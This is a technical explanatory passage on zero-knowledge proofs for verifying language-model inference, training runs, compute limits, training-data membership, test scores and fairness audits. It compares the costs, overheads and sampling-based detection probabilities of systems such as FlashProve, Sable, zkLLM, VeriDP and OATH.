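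Anthropic compared the computing needed to prove answers with the computing needed to serve them using vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. vLLM ran Maverick in an 8-bit floating-point format on eight H100s. Per GPU, the overhead of proving was about 72 times across the runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A provider that wanted to prove every reply would thus need 70 to 95 GPUs making proofs for each GPU that answers users.

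The speed of 110 tokens a second measures how many tokens the prover passes through the model. But by default each proof confirms only the next token, so a batch of 24 requests confirms just 24 tokens.

A request can also have at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, which rules out most work with documents or computer code. The developers built their integer model by converting a third party's 4-bit copy of Maverick's weights. A valid proof therefore applies to this converted model and would not show that a service runs the weights as Meta released them. Constantin quotes a description of the project as "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

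### Security theorems and running code

Complicated cryptographic software often contains mistakes, and one missing check can let a prover forge proofs. FlashProve's developers tried to reduce this risk with Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. They proved three theorems about the protocol, one each for completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

They also wrote two verifiers, a C++ program for everyday use and a slower one in Lean that serves as a reference. A Lean proof establishes that the reference verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ program has no such proof, but it gave the same result as the reference verifier on every test proof. A regulator with a lot at stake and few proofs to check could run the Lean verifier.

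Pogorelec reports that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs) and that the team doesn't promise they match. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not whether those definitions describe what the paper's readers have in mind. If the formal definition of the model rounded a number differently from the paper, for example, every theorem could be correct and still concern a slightly different function. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and the developers supply an interactive visualizer to help.

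No formal proof covers the prover's code. This matters less to someone who only wants to detect substitution, because soundness holds whatever the prover does. But a mistake in the code could leak information about the weights or prevent an honest provider from proving a genuine reply, so the provider has more reason to worry about it than the public does.

### Where the time goes

GPUs run language models quickly because they have special circuits for multiplying matrices of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proof systems mostly calculate with field elements of 31 to 256 bits, and until recently they did not use those circuits. They must also commit to the model's intermediate values, most of which ordinary inference can discard immediately.

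Xia and colleagues measured which steps take the most time in six publicly available provers and found no common bottleneck. In zkLLM, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, opening commitments took the largest share of the time (35.9 percent). This step proves that particular values match what the prover committed to earlier. At 2,048 tokens, its share fell to 25.5 percent, while rerunning the model in finite-field arithmetic took 44 percent. In Expander, tested on a single block of a language model, sumchecks took 80 to 85 percent of the time. In ZKTorch, commitments took 56 percent.

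Special chips may not make proofs much faster soon if they speed up only one step. If that step takes 40 percent of the time and a new chip makes it eight times faster, the total time falls by 35 percent, so the whole proof is only about 1.5 times faster. Chimera, a GPU system that Xia and colleagues review, had similar results. It made its sumchecks about eight times faster but its complete proofs only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. Of the 20 hardware designs in the review, developers had tested only three on neural networks, and all those networks were for images.

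Better programming isn't sure to shorten proving time either. Xia and colleagues made four successive changes to zkLLM that each looked like an improvement. Keeping the prover running between jobs saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping intermediate results off the disk saved 1.3. But a new method for the elliptic-curve calculations added 1.3 seconds, and a new way of generating the intermediate values added 2.2. Overall, the proving time for one layer fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

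Memory often determines whether a proof is possible. DeepProve needed 60 GB of main memory to prove 64 tokens of the 270-million-parameter Gemma model, and 260 GB for 1,024 tokens. It failed on a GPU with 40 GB but worked on one with 80 GB. Xia and colleagues could not get it to prove a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration.

Some of the proving work concerns the weights and hardly grows with the amount of text. When Xia and colleagues doubled zkLLM's prompt from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, proving took only 1.42 times as long. Solberg found a similar effect from batching in Sable, where four sequences of 4,096 tokens took 2.74 times as long as one. But one long sequence takes longer to prove than several short ones with the same total length, because a language model can use all the earlier tokens when processing each token, and the number of such pairs grows with the square of the sequence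 length. Sable took 398 seconds for a single sequence of 16,384 tokens, compared with 253 seconds for the four shorter ones.

Provers can also trade proof size against proving time. Xia and colleagues compared elliptic-curve and hash-based commitments on the same block of a language model. The hash-based proof was about seven times larger, but the prover needed about a third less time and the verifier about 60 percent less. The two versions also used different finite fields, which may explain part of the difference. FlashProve and Sable both use hashes, and their proofs are far larger than zkLLM's.

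### Why the figures are hard to compare

Solberg divides proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The table below uses this measure for four systems that prove large models on one GPU. For Attestable, the figure is calculated from the company's reported speed, assuming that Gemma 4 31B uses all its parameters for every token.

| System | Model and parameters used per token | GPU | Tokens per second | Proof size | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
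|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | A100 | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB | 30.2 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | 0.61 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion | H100 | 111 | 18.8 MB | 0.56 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 135 MiB | 0.69 |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3.3 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 48 | 106 MiB | 6.27 |

This measure has fallen about fiftyfold since zkLLM, partly because of better hardware. Solberg's GPU, for example, has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as the A100 and runs them faster.

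Ranking the newer systems would mean little because they prove different things. Sable covers whole replies but doesn't hide the weights, while FlashProve hides the weights but by default confirms only one token. FlashProve's test also used short texts, where the work that grows with the square of the text's length hardly matters. Sable's two rows differ by a factor of nine. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts, and Sable has to handle the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights even though each token uses only 3.3 billion.

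Overheads are even less comparable than speeds because they also depend on how fast the ordinary computation was, and a slower computation gives a lower overhead. For a 4,096-token sequence with Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg reports an overhead of 50 relative to Solberg's own program for serving the integer model. The same proof has an overhead of about 90 relative to SGLang, a common serving program, running an 8-bit floating-point version. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overhead seems to be only 17, but mainly because Solberg's program generates text slowly with that model. Relative to the time needed just to read the 4,096 tokens, the overhead is 41.

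Published times don't always hold on other machines or with other versions of the code. Xia and colleagues repeated one DeepProve test and got 57.1 tokens a minute, close to the 64 its developers had reported. They also timed zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, and 32 such layers would take about 25.5 minutes. zkLLM's developers had reported about half that time for a model nearly twice as large. Xia and colleagues don't treat this as a failed replication, because they used a revised version of the public code and a different type of A100 card.

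They also found that the code they were timing did not tie the weight values to the claim being proved. When they changed only the weights, the proof still passed. The fault is in that version of the code, not in zkLLM's method, but a customer who relied on that code would have had no protection against a provider that swapped the model.

### Proving a sample of the answers

Solberg calculates that, at a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, or 4.4 cents per request if four such requests share a proof. A proof for a single 16,384-token request costs 28 cents. If an H100 rented for the same hourly price, a FlashProve proof for 1,024 tokens would cost about 0.6 cents in a batch of 24. These sums are small for an auditor with a few hundred test questions but a problem for a provider, because proving every answer would multiply its computing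 costs by 40 or more.

A provider could instead commit to every answer and prove only a few. Xia and colleagues discuss this approach as "commit first, prove later". With an integer model, committing takes almost no computation. The provider hashes the request, the reply, the settings and the random seed, and keeps a copy of them. The copy is enough to repeat the computation exactly if someone asks for a proof. Someone other than the provider must choose which answers to prove, at random and after the commitment. Otherwise the provider could use the genuine model only where it expected a check.

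Suppose that 1 percent of answers need a proof. With FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94, the added cost is 0.72 to 0.94 times the ordinary GPU time, so the provider's computing bill nearly doubles. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model for one answer escapes with a probability of 99 percent. If it does this n times, the probability that at least one substituted answer is in the sample is

> 1 − 0.99^n

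This is about 10 percent for 10 substituted answers, 63 percent for 100 and 95 percent for 300. At 459 it passes 99 percent.

For a service that handles a million 1,024-token requests a day, the sample requires 10,000 proofs a day. One H100 can make about 9,400 a day, so the provider would need slightly more than one. The verifier would have to download 188 GB a day and keep about two and a half processor threads busy. A well-equipped university group could manage that, and a regulator certainly could.

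The sampling rate can be much lower if the aim is to catch large-scale fraud. Sampling 0.1 percent of answers adds only 7 to 9 percent to ordinary GPU time, and the chance of detection reaches 95 percent after about 3,000 substituted answers. A provider that sent 1 percent of a million daily requests to a cheaper model would substitute 10,000 answers a day, and its chance of going undetected for one day would be about 1 in 22,000.

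Penalties make sampling a stronger deterrent. If 1 percent of answers are checked, a provider that substitutes a cheaper model loses money on average when the penalty for each detected substitution is more than 100 times the saving per answer. If the cheaper model saves half a cent per answer, a penalty of more than 50 cents is enough.

Sampling is a poor defence against someone who wants to change only a few answers. According to Razzaq, one use Anthropic has in mind is helping laboratories detect tampering with their own servers. An attacker might need to alter only one reply, such as code meant for a particular company, and a 1 percent sample would miss it 99 times out of 100. In such cases, a provider would have to prove every answer it gives to the users or systems at risk.

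Song's FlashProve-Next samples within each reply instead, so that every reply can have a proof. The prototype still took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof about a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, though checking such a proof takes about 10 milliseconds.

The 95 percent figure for 300 answers also assumes that every substituted answer in the sample fails its check. FlashProve's default setting doesn't guarantee this, because it tests only one token, and a cheaper model will often choose the same token as the genuine one. If the two agree 80 percent of the time, checking 300 answers has only about a 45 percent chance of detecting substitution, and reaching 95 percent requires checking about 1,500.

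The sampling scheme would have to count a missing proof as a failed one. Otherwise, a cheating provider could report a technical fault whenever the sample included a substituted answer. Requests above the prover's length limit would go unchecked, and a provider could save the most money by cheating on those. Checking also raises a privacy problem, because whoever checks a proof sees both the request and the reply. Users can check their own conversations without losing privacy, but an official who samples a service's traffic would be reading other people's conversations.

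Finally, the provider must serve the integer model to everyone, because it doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove. Solberg's program took 1.86 seconds to read 4,096 tokens and generate 16 more. SGLang did nearly the same work in about 1.06 seconds with the 8-bit floating-point version. A more polished program could probably narrow this gap. For now, the slower serving adds about 75 percent to the cost of every answer, while Sable proofs for 1 percent of the answers would add about 90 percent.

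## Prototypes and estimates: proving claims about training and data

Training a large model can take millions of steps, and a full proof of training has to cover all of them. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples (the forward pass). The training program then works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error (the backward pass) and adjusts the weights (the update).

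A model with a single weight shows the sequence. Suppose the weight w is 3, the input is 2 and the correct output is 10. The forward pass gives 3 · 2 = 6, which is 4 too low. If the error measure is half the squared difference, its slope with respect to w, called the *gradient*, is (6 − 10) · 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update gives w = 3 + 0.1 · 8 = 3.8, and the model's next answer to the same input is 7.6.

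The prover has to show that all three calculations are right, then start again from 3.8. In a large network, the backward pass usually needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass, so a training step takes about three times the arithmetic of running the model on the same text. The prover must also account for the gradients. The weights keep changing too, so the prover can't rely on a single commitment to them the way FlashProve does.

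For a run of T steps, the statement could be this:

> The prover knows a dataset D and weights W0, W1, ..., WT such that Com(D) = d, Com(W0) = c0, Com(WT) = c, and each set of weights after W0 results from applying the stated update rule to the previous set and the next batch from D.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training hide the data and weights but usually reveal the update rule. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof or the checking program essentially contains the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

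### Proving every step

*zkDL* (2023) describes its system as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. Kaizen followed in 2024 and proved complete training steps for VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million weights. Each step took 882 seconds to prove, according to the comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, for a model about 40,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Verifying a Kaizen proof took only 130 milliseconds.

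*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles language models with billions of weights by focusing on a kind of training that takes less computation. The system, later renamed VeriLoRA, covers *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a finished model for a new task. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million entries, the trainer might learn one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, then add their product to the original, which leaves only 65,536 numbers to train.

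The proof still has to cover both the forward pass of the text through the whole model and the backward pass of the gradients. On one A100 GPU, proving a step with a single training example took 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. If the prover could reuse none of these commitments, one pass over 1,000 examples would take between three and nine days. Verifying each step took less than four seconds.

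Xia and colleagues timed VeriLoRA again, though the test was not fully independent because Taotao Wang co-wrote both papers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, proving took 38 seconds for an example of 64 tokens and 253 seconds for one of 2,048. Opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at either length. Almost everything else increased with the length of the text, including verification time, which rose from 12 to 40 seconds.

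They estimated that the 253 seconds was about 11,100 times as long as an ordinary step, whereas VeriLoRA's developers had reported a factor of about 1,000. The larger figure implies an ordinary step of 23 milliseconds. An A100 running at its theoretical peak would need about 90 milliseconds for the forward pass alone, so the baseline can't have covered the whole model, and the ratio is hard to interpret. Even a factor of 1,000 is far higher than the factors of 40 to 95 for the best proofs of inference.

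Another LoRA system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and merges the proofs of all steps into one certificate. The published results don't include the model's size, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

### Proving that training followed a privacy rule

Sometimes an outsider cares about only one feature of the training procedure. Models can memorize individual training examples, such as a patient's record, and reveal them later. *Differential privacy* limits this risk by requiring that no single example has much effect on the outcome of training. If A is the training procedure, and the datasets D and D′ differ in one example, then for every set S of possible outcomes:

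> Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) is in S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including someone's record can make no outcome more than about 10.5 percent likelier.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes the standard way to train a network under this rule, which adds two operations to each training step. The program first shortens, or *clips*, any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. Suppose the maximum length is 1 and a batch has two examples with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise is (−0.3, 0.2), the program gets (0.6, 1.4), divides by the batch size of two, and uses (0.3, 0.7) for the update.

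Noise usually makes the model less accurate, so a trainer has a motive to leave it out. Tests on the finished model can't rule this out. Auditors can try to extract training examples, but a failed attack doesn't show that a better one would fail too. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) notes that such audits establish only lower bounds on the privacy loss. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) goes further and proves that a training algorithm can pass any black-box audit even if it contains a backdoor that reveals the entire training set when activated.

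Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore had the trainer prove that it followed the procedure. Their proof took about 100 hours for a simple classifier with 41,000 parameters, and the auditor had to stay online throughout.

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) made the result much easier to check. Its prover shows that, at every step, the batch came from the committed dataset and the trainer computed and clipped the gradients correctly, then added the right kind of noise. The trainer can't choose the random seed for the noise, which prevents it from trying seeds until one produces hardly any noise. Each new proof certifies the ones before it, so the final proof is 3 to 4 KB and takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to verify, however long the training lasts.

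Making the proof is still slow. Xia and colleagues list 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core, for networks of up to 11.2 million parameters, with memory as the main limit. At the slower rate, one pass over 50,000 examples would take nearly five days. The delay is hard to avoid because, with current algorithms, the computing needed to verify differential privacy grows with the computing needed for training. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* presents an algorithm without this limitation, but only for convex problems, a mathematically simple class that excludes deep neural networks.

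### Proving the result instead of the steps

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT system, published in October 2026, leaves the training steps out of the proof. The auditor first chooses a measure of success and an acceptable range of values. The trainer then commits to the finished weights, and the auditor reveals the test texts only after that. The trainer runs the model on them, reports the result, and proves that the committed weights produce it. This takes a forward pass but no backward pass, so the computation needed doesn't depend on how long training lasted.

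The usual measure is the *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.25 at the next, the loss over the two positions is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 = 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. A company that says it has trained a model on medical literature could prove that the model has a low average loss on medical articles the auditor chooses. Liang and colleagues cite published experiments in which such training reduced the average loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference large enough to detect despite the rounding in the proof's arithmetic.

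For 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. A one-time commitment to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds. To estimate the proving times, they timed the main operations separately on artificial data, interpolated some of the timings, and added them up according to each model's dimensions. They give no time for a complete proof about a real trained model.

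zkLLMPoT doesn't prove anything about training, so a company that had copied a competitor's weights could pass the same check. Committing to the model first only prevents the company from adapting it to the test after seeing the test. The auditor still needs fresh texts, because the model may have memorized articles that have been online for years. The check may be enough for a buyer who wants a model that is good at medical questions, but a regulator who wants to know what data or how much computing went into the model has to look at the training run itself.

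### A proposal for the largest training runs

None of these prototypes comes close to proving a run of *pretraining*, the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes checking such runs by proving only small, randomly chosen parts of them. Earlier systems such as VeriML also proved a random selection of steps, but only for simple models. Xia and colleagues cite the 2026 paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

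Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that commits to the starting weights, the dataset and a specification of the training procedure. The specification, which stays secret, covers the model's layers, the order of the data, the random seeds and how the hardware rounds numbers. The auditor picks random items from the dataset, and the trainer proves that it ran one complete training step on them as specified.

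During training, the GPUs hash six tables of intermediate values per layer at every step. The trainer publishes the hashes in a chain where each entry depends on the one before, so it can't rewrite the record later. It also keeps the weights from recent steps. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the weights from 100 steps take up 81 terabytes. To answer questions about older steps, the trainer has to either keep everything or replay the training from a saved checkpoint.

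So far, all the evidence comes from the trainer, who could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The proposal therefore adds an independent source of evidence, a device on the cables between the machines that hashes the data passing through. The trainer's record has to match these hashes. Ideally, the auditor owns the device. A weaker version uses signed software running on network cards in the trainer's own machines.

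The auditor also commits to a secret random number before training and reveals it only after the trainer's record is closed. This number determines which steps, layers and entries the trainer must prove. The trainer repeats the chosen calculations from the stored weights, and the proof checks selected values against the published hashes. It uses the actual floating-point arithmetic, including rounding, which takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

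Rounding rules out Freivalds' shortcut for checking matrix products, so the proof recomputes individual entries. One of the products in Llama 3.1 405B has 33.6 million entries for a text of 2,048 tokens. The proof checks 4,605 of them, about 7,300 times less work than checking them all. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the probability of missing every wrong one is 0.99^4605, or about 1 in 10^20. But if only one entry is wrong, the probability of finding it is about 1 in 7,300.

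Sampling training steps, like sampling a provider's answers, can miss a few targeted changes. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest about 10,000 small checks, several hundred larger ones and 10 proofs of complete steps. If the trainer secretly used unapproved data in ten steps, the small checks would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. To detect the change, a check would also have to test an operation that the change affected.

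### Measurements and estimates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the total extra cost to the trainer at 2 to 10 percent, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million training run. They contrast this with an estimate, reported by Baker and colleagues in 2025, that proofs would have an overhead of about 500,000 times.

The older figure is the cost of proving the training computation, while the newer one is mostly the cost of running the training in a way that someone could check later. The proofs would add about $326,000, mainly because they cover so little of the run. By the proposal's own figures, proving a single complete step would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost about $14,000, even with only a sample of each matrix product checked. Proving all 100,000 steps this way would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training.

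Even $14,000 may be too low, because the calculation assumes 2,048 tokens. A step in a large training run processes millions, and each entry in the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over all of them.

The best-supported part of the 2 to 10 percent overhead is the slowdown from making training repeatable bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100 GPUs. Training slowed by 1.6 percent with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent with 4,096 and 8.2 percent with 8,192. The team then applied the same percentages to a model nearly 60 times larger.

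That test spread the model over the GPUs in a relatively convenient way. Large runs usually also split individual layers among the GPUs of one machine, and with layers split this way, the repeatable communication methods lost 64 to 89 percent of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom software could remove most of this loss, but they haven't written it.

For the hashing, they report an overhead of 1.6 to 3.3 percent with a simple program and expect 0.5 to 1.5 percent from a better one. They say this still needs testing under realistic conditions. The proving costs are estimated from an assumed speed of a million equations per second per GPU and a figure of 90 equations per operation, which could turn out to be anywhere between 50 and 150.

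They also estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. That schedule depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in its native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done yet. The first goal is to do this for a model with a million parameters, and if that fails, they would have to redesign the protocol. Thirty-six months therefore seems optimistic, though the problems are separate enough for different groups to work on them at once.

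The proposal does not yet cover several common features of current training:

- mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, where the path through the network depends on the data
- reinforcement learning after pretraining, where the model learns from text that it generates itself
- runs spread over several data centres, where different parties may control different cables
- traffic between GPUs inside one machine, which a device on the outside cables can't see

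Hardware faults are another difficulty. By the proposal's estimate, a run of this size would have between 100 and 1,000 errors that the hardware doesn't detect. An auditor who finds a wrong number would need a way to tell whether a chip failed or the trainer cheated, and a dishonest trainer could try to pass off its changes as faults.

### Proving that a run stayed within a compute limit

The most promising use of the scheme is to enforce a limit on total computation. The trainer commits to a maximum in advance, and the proof of each step includes a running total. If the limit is 10^25 arithmetic operations and each step takes 2 × 10^20, the total reaches the limit after 50,000 steps, and the trainer can't produce a valid proof for step 50,001.

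To get around the limit, the trainer would have to use more computing than its specification implies, and such a large deviation leaves many traces. If the layers are wider than declared, the committed weights don't fit the declared dimensions. Extra layers change the gradients and increase network traffic, and extra steps show up as additional exchanges between the machines.

Extra data requires sampling. If the trainer uses α times as much data as it declared and spreads it evenly over the run, Q random checks expose it with this probability:

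> 1 − 1/α^Q

If a trainer used twice as much data as it declared, seven checks would have a 99 percent chance of detecting the excess. If it used 10 percent more than it declared, 49 checks would be needed for the same chance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a basic set of checks for a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The checks would cover only declared training runs on machines that the auditor could monitor.

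### Proving that a document was in the data, or wasn't

An author may want to know whether a company trained a model on a particular book. A Merkle tree makes one half of this question easy. Suppose the dataset consists of four documents, A, B, C and D, with the hashes a, b, c and d. The developer publishes the root:

> ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d), root = H(ab, cd)

To prove that C is in the dataset, the developer supplies d and ab. Anyone who has C can compute c, then H(c, d), then the root, and compare it with the published root. A zero-knowledge proof can hide even d and ab.

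This shows that C belongs to the committed collection, but not that the model learned from it. To show that the model did, the developer also needs a proof of training that ties each batch to the root, as VeriDP's does.

Suppose the developer wants to prove that a copyrighted text X is *not* in the dataset. Proving that C is in the dataset doesn't rule out that A, B or D is X. The developer has to prove that the hash of X differs from a, b, c and d, and that the tree has no other entries. Because the claim covers the whole committed set, a dataset of a billion documents requires a billion comparisons.

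Sorting the hashes reduces the work for each additional text. Suppose the four hashes in increasing order are 12, 35, 61 and 88, and the hash of X is 47. If X were in the tree, its hash would be between 35 and 61. The developer shows that these two are neighbours, which proves that X is not in the tree. This proof needs only two short paths through the tree, but the developer must first prove, once, that the whole list is sorted.

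Either method detects only exact copies. Changing "colour" to "color" anywhere in a novel, or deleting the title page, gives it a completely different hash. The developer could instead hash every sequence of, say, ten words and prove that none of the novel's sequences occurs in the data. That would catch copies with small changes, but not paraphrases or translations.

To cover those, the parties would need to agree on a program that tests whether one text is too similar to another, and the developer would have to prove the program's result for every document. Even a valid proof's usefulness would depend on how accurately the program identifies texts that are too similar.

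Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running such a program on a random sample of the dataset. This works for claims about proportions. If the program flags none of 10,000 sampled documents, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that it would flag less than 0.03 percent of the whole. In a dataset of a billion documents, that could still be almost 300,000 documents. The sample is nearly useless to an author whose book appears once, because it has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the book.

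The author could also ask for a zkLLMPoT proof of the model's loss on the book. An unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorized the book. A normal loss doesn't rule out that the developer trained on it, because a model can learn from a text without memorizing it.

Proving that a model wasn't trained on particular data also requires knowing where the training started. VeriLoRA's proofs begin with a finished base model, so a developer could prove that its fine-tuning data didn't contain any of a novel even if the base model had been trained on all of it.

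## Experiments: proving test scores, fairness and other audit results

Test scores are easier to prove than facts about training because the prover needs only the finished weights and a set of questions. Researchers could therefore try such proofs early, on small models.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme with two stages. In the first, the developer commits to the weights, runs the model on a test set and makes a proof of inference for each question. Anyone can then check that all the proofs carry the same fingerprint of the weights, and calculate the score. This stage alone shows only that the developer *has* a model with that score.

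In the second stage, once the model is in service, a user who doubts an answer can challenge it, and the provider must then prove that weights with the same fingerprint produced it. Each challenge covers only one answer, so users who want to check the whole service must challenge answers at random.

South and colleagues tried this on eight kinds of model:

| Model | Parameters | Seconds to prove one output |
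|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 |
| Support vector machine | 30 | 0.3 |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3,600 | 0.3 |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 |
| LSTM | 29,000 | 35 |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 |
| Decoder of a variational autoencoder | 1,065,000 | 142 |

The first three models are classical statistical methods. The perceptron and the convolutional network recognize handwritten digits, the LSTM and nanoGPT predict text, and the decoder generates pictures of faces. nanoGPT has a quarter of the decoder's parameters but performs about four times as many operations, and its proof took 20 times as long. Proving nanoGPT also required a 219 GB file of proving parameters.

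At these speeds, proving the perceptron's score on 10,000 digits would take 50 minutes. Proving nanoGPT's score on 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take one machine 32 days, even if each answer were a single token.

Proofs of inference have become much faster since then. At the speed Anthropic reported for FlashProve, one H100 could prove 1,000 single-token answers from Llama 4 Maverick in under three hours, if each question were 1,024 tokens long.

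Scores are harder to prove when the answers are longer, because the proof also has to cover the marking. If the test asks for code, the prover has to show what happened when the code ran. If another AI model grades the answers, the prover has to show that the model graded them correctly. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this for reward models, which score a language model's answers and often guide its training. Their proofs took 50 to 206 seconds per score for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the largest of which has 32,000 times as many parameters as nanoGPT.

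The integer version of the grader picked the same answer as the original in 93.5 to 99 percent of comparisons. Liao and colleagues claim to prove only that the score came from the declared model, not that a grader is unbiased or well trained.

### Audits of hidden models and data

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a system that lets outsiders ask about the training data too. The developer first proves that training on a committed dataset produced the model's weights. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns its value with a proof.

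The experiments used MobileNet v2, an image classifier with up to 3.5 million parameters, and a film recommender with about a million. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds for the full-sized MobileNet, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The cost of proving complete training runs was estimated from such measurements.

One of their audits tests whether a recommender suppresses an item, such as a post on social media. The function F compares the item's score with the scores of randomly chosen items and returns the share that it beats. The number of comparisons depends on how exact the answer has to be. For a margin of error m and a 5 percent chance of exceeding it in a given direction, a standard bound gives

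> n = ln(20) / (2m²)

With m = 0.05, this is 600 comparisons, and the proof cost $0.42. With m = 0.01, it is 14,979 comparisons, which cost $10.59.

A copyright audit proves that no image in the training set is too similar to the copyright holder's image, by an agreed measure of similarity. It cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower pictures, or about 10 cents per picture. The most expensive audit cost $8,456. It examined how the film recommender's suggestions would change with different inputs or training settings, which required training the model twice. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the average cost of a financial audit of a large American company, $13 million. The comparison is not very informative, because a financial audit covers a whole company and theirs covered one small model.

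All these results depend on the committed data being genuine. ZKAudit does not protect against a developer who manipulates the data before committing to them. If a social network first deletes some posts from its records, the proof will give the correct ranking for the incomplete records. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore say that a complete audit also needs proof that the data came unaltered from the right database and that the developer prepared them correctly.

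### Two kinds of fairness

Fairness can mean treating similar people alike or treating groups alike, and researchers have built proofs for both.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, took the first meaning. Each applicant receives a decision and a number ε, with a proof that the model would make the same decision for anyone whose other data differ from the applicant's by no more than ε, whatever their gender or other protected characteristic. Written as a formula, with x* for the applicant and d for the distance between two people's data, ignoring protected characteristics:

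> If d(x, x*) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x*)

Suppose the model approves an applicant. If the prover sets the applicant's gender to male, the data would have to change by 0.4 before the model refused. If it sets the gender to female, a change of 0.25 would be enough. The certificate is the smaller number, 0.25. If changing the gender alone reversed the decision, the correct certificate would be 0.

FairProof handles networks that divide the space of possible applicants into regions with flat sides. The prover starts in the applicant's region and searches outwards until it reaches a side where the decision changes. It proves a lower bound on the applicant's distance from such a side, because the exact distance would take much more computing. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so Yadav and colleagues used very small networks, the largest with hidden layers of eight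 and two neurons. On a German dataset of loan applicants, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 KB in size.

FairProof doesn't use a test sample, so nobody can influence the result by choosing one. But it relies on the applicant's data being true and the distance measure being sensible. A postcode counts as ordinary data, even if nearly everyone there belongs to the same ethnic group.

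Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, compared groups instead. Their system proves that the approval rates of two groups differ by no more than a public limit. It does this in three phases:

1. The provider commits to a model and a calibration dataset. It adjusts the pass mark for each group until the gap on that dataset is within the limit, then proves that it is.
2. Whenever the model answers a customer, the customer sends the auditor a hash of the request and the answer. This phase takes about a quarter of a second.
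3. The provider proves that the gap across all recorded requests is within the limit. For a random sample from each group, it also proves that the committed model gave the recorded answer and that the record matches the customer's hash.

To shift the measured gap by an amount s, a provider has to falsify at least a share s/2 of one group's records. If the auditor checks v records from each group, the chance of catching this is at least

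> 1 − (1 − s/2)^v

With 3,800 records per group, a provider that shifts the gap by one percentage point has about a 1 in 190 million chance of going undetected. For a shift of a quarter of a point, the chance is up to 0.9 percent.

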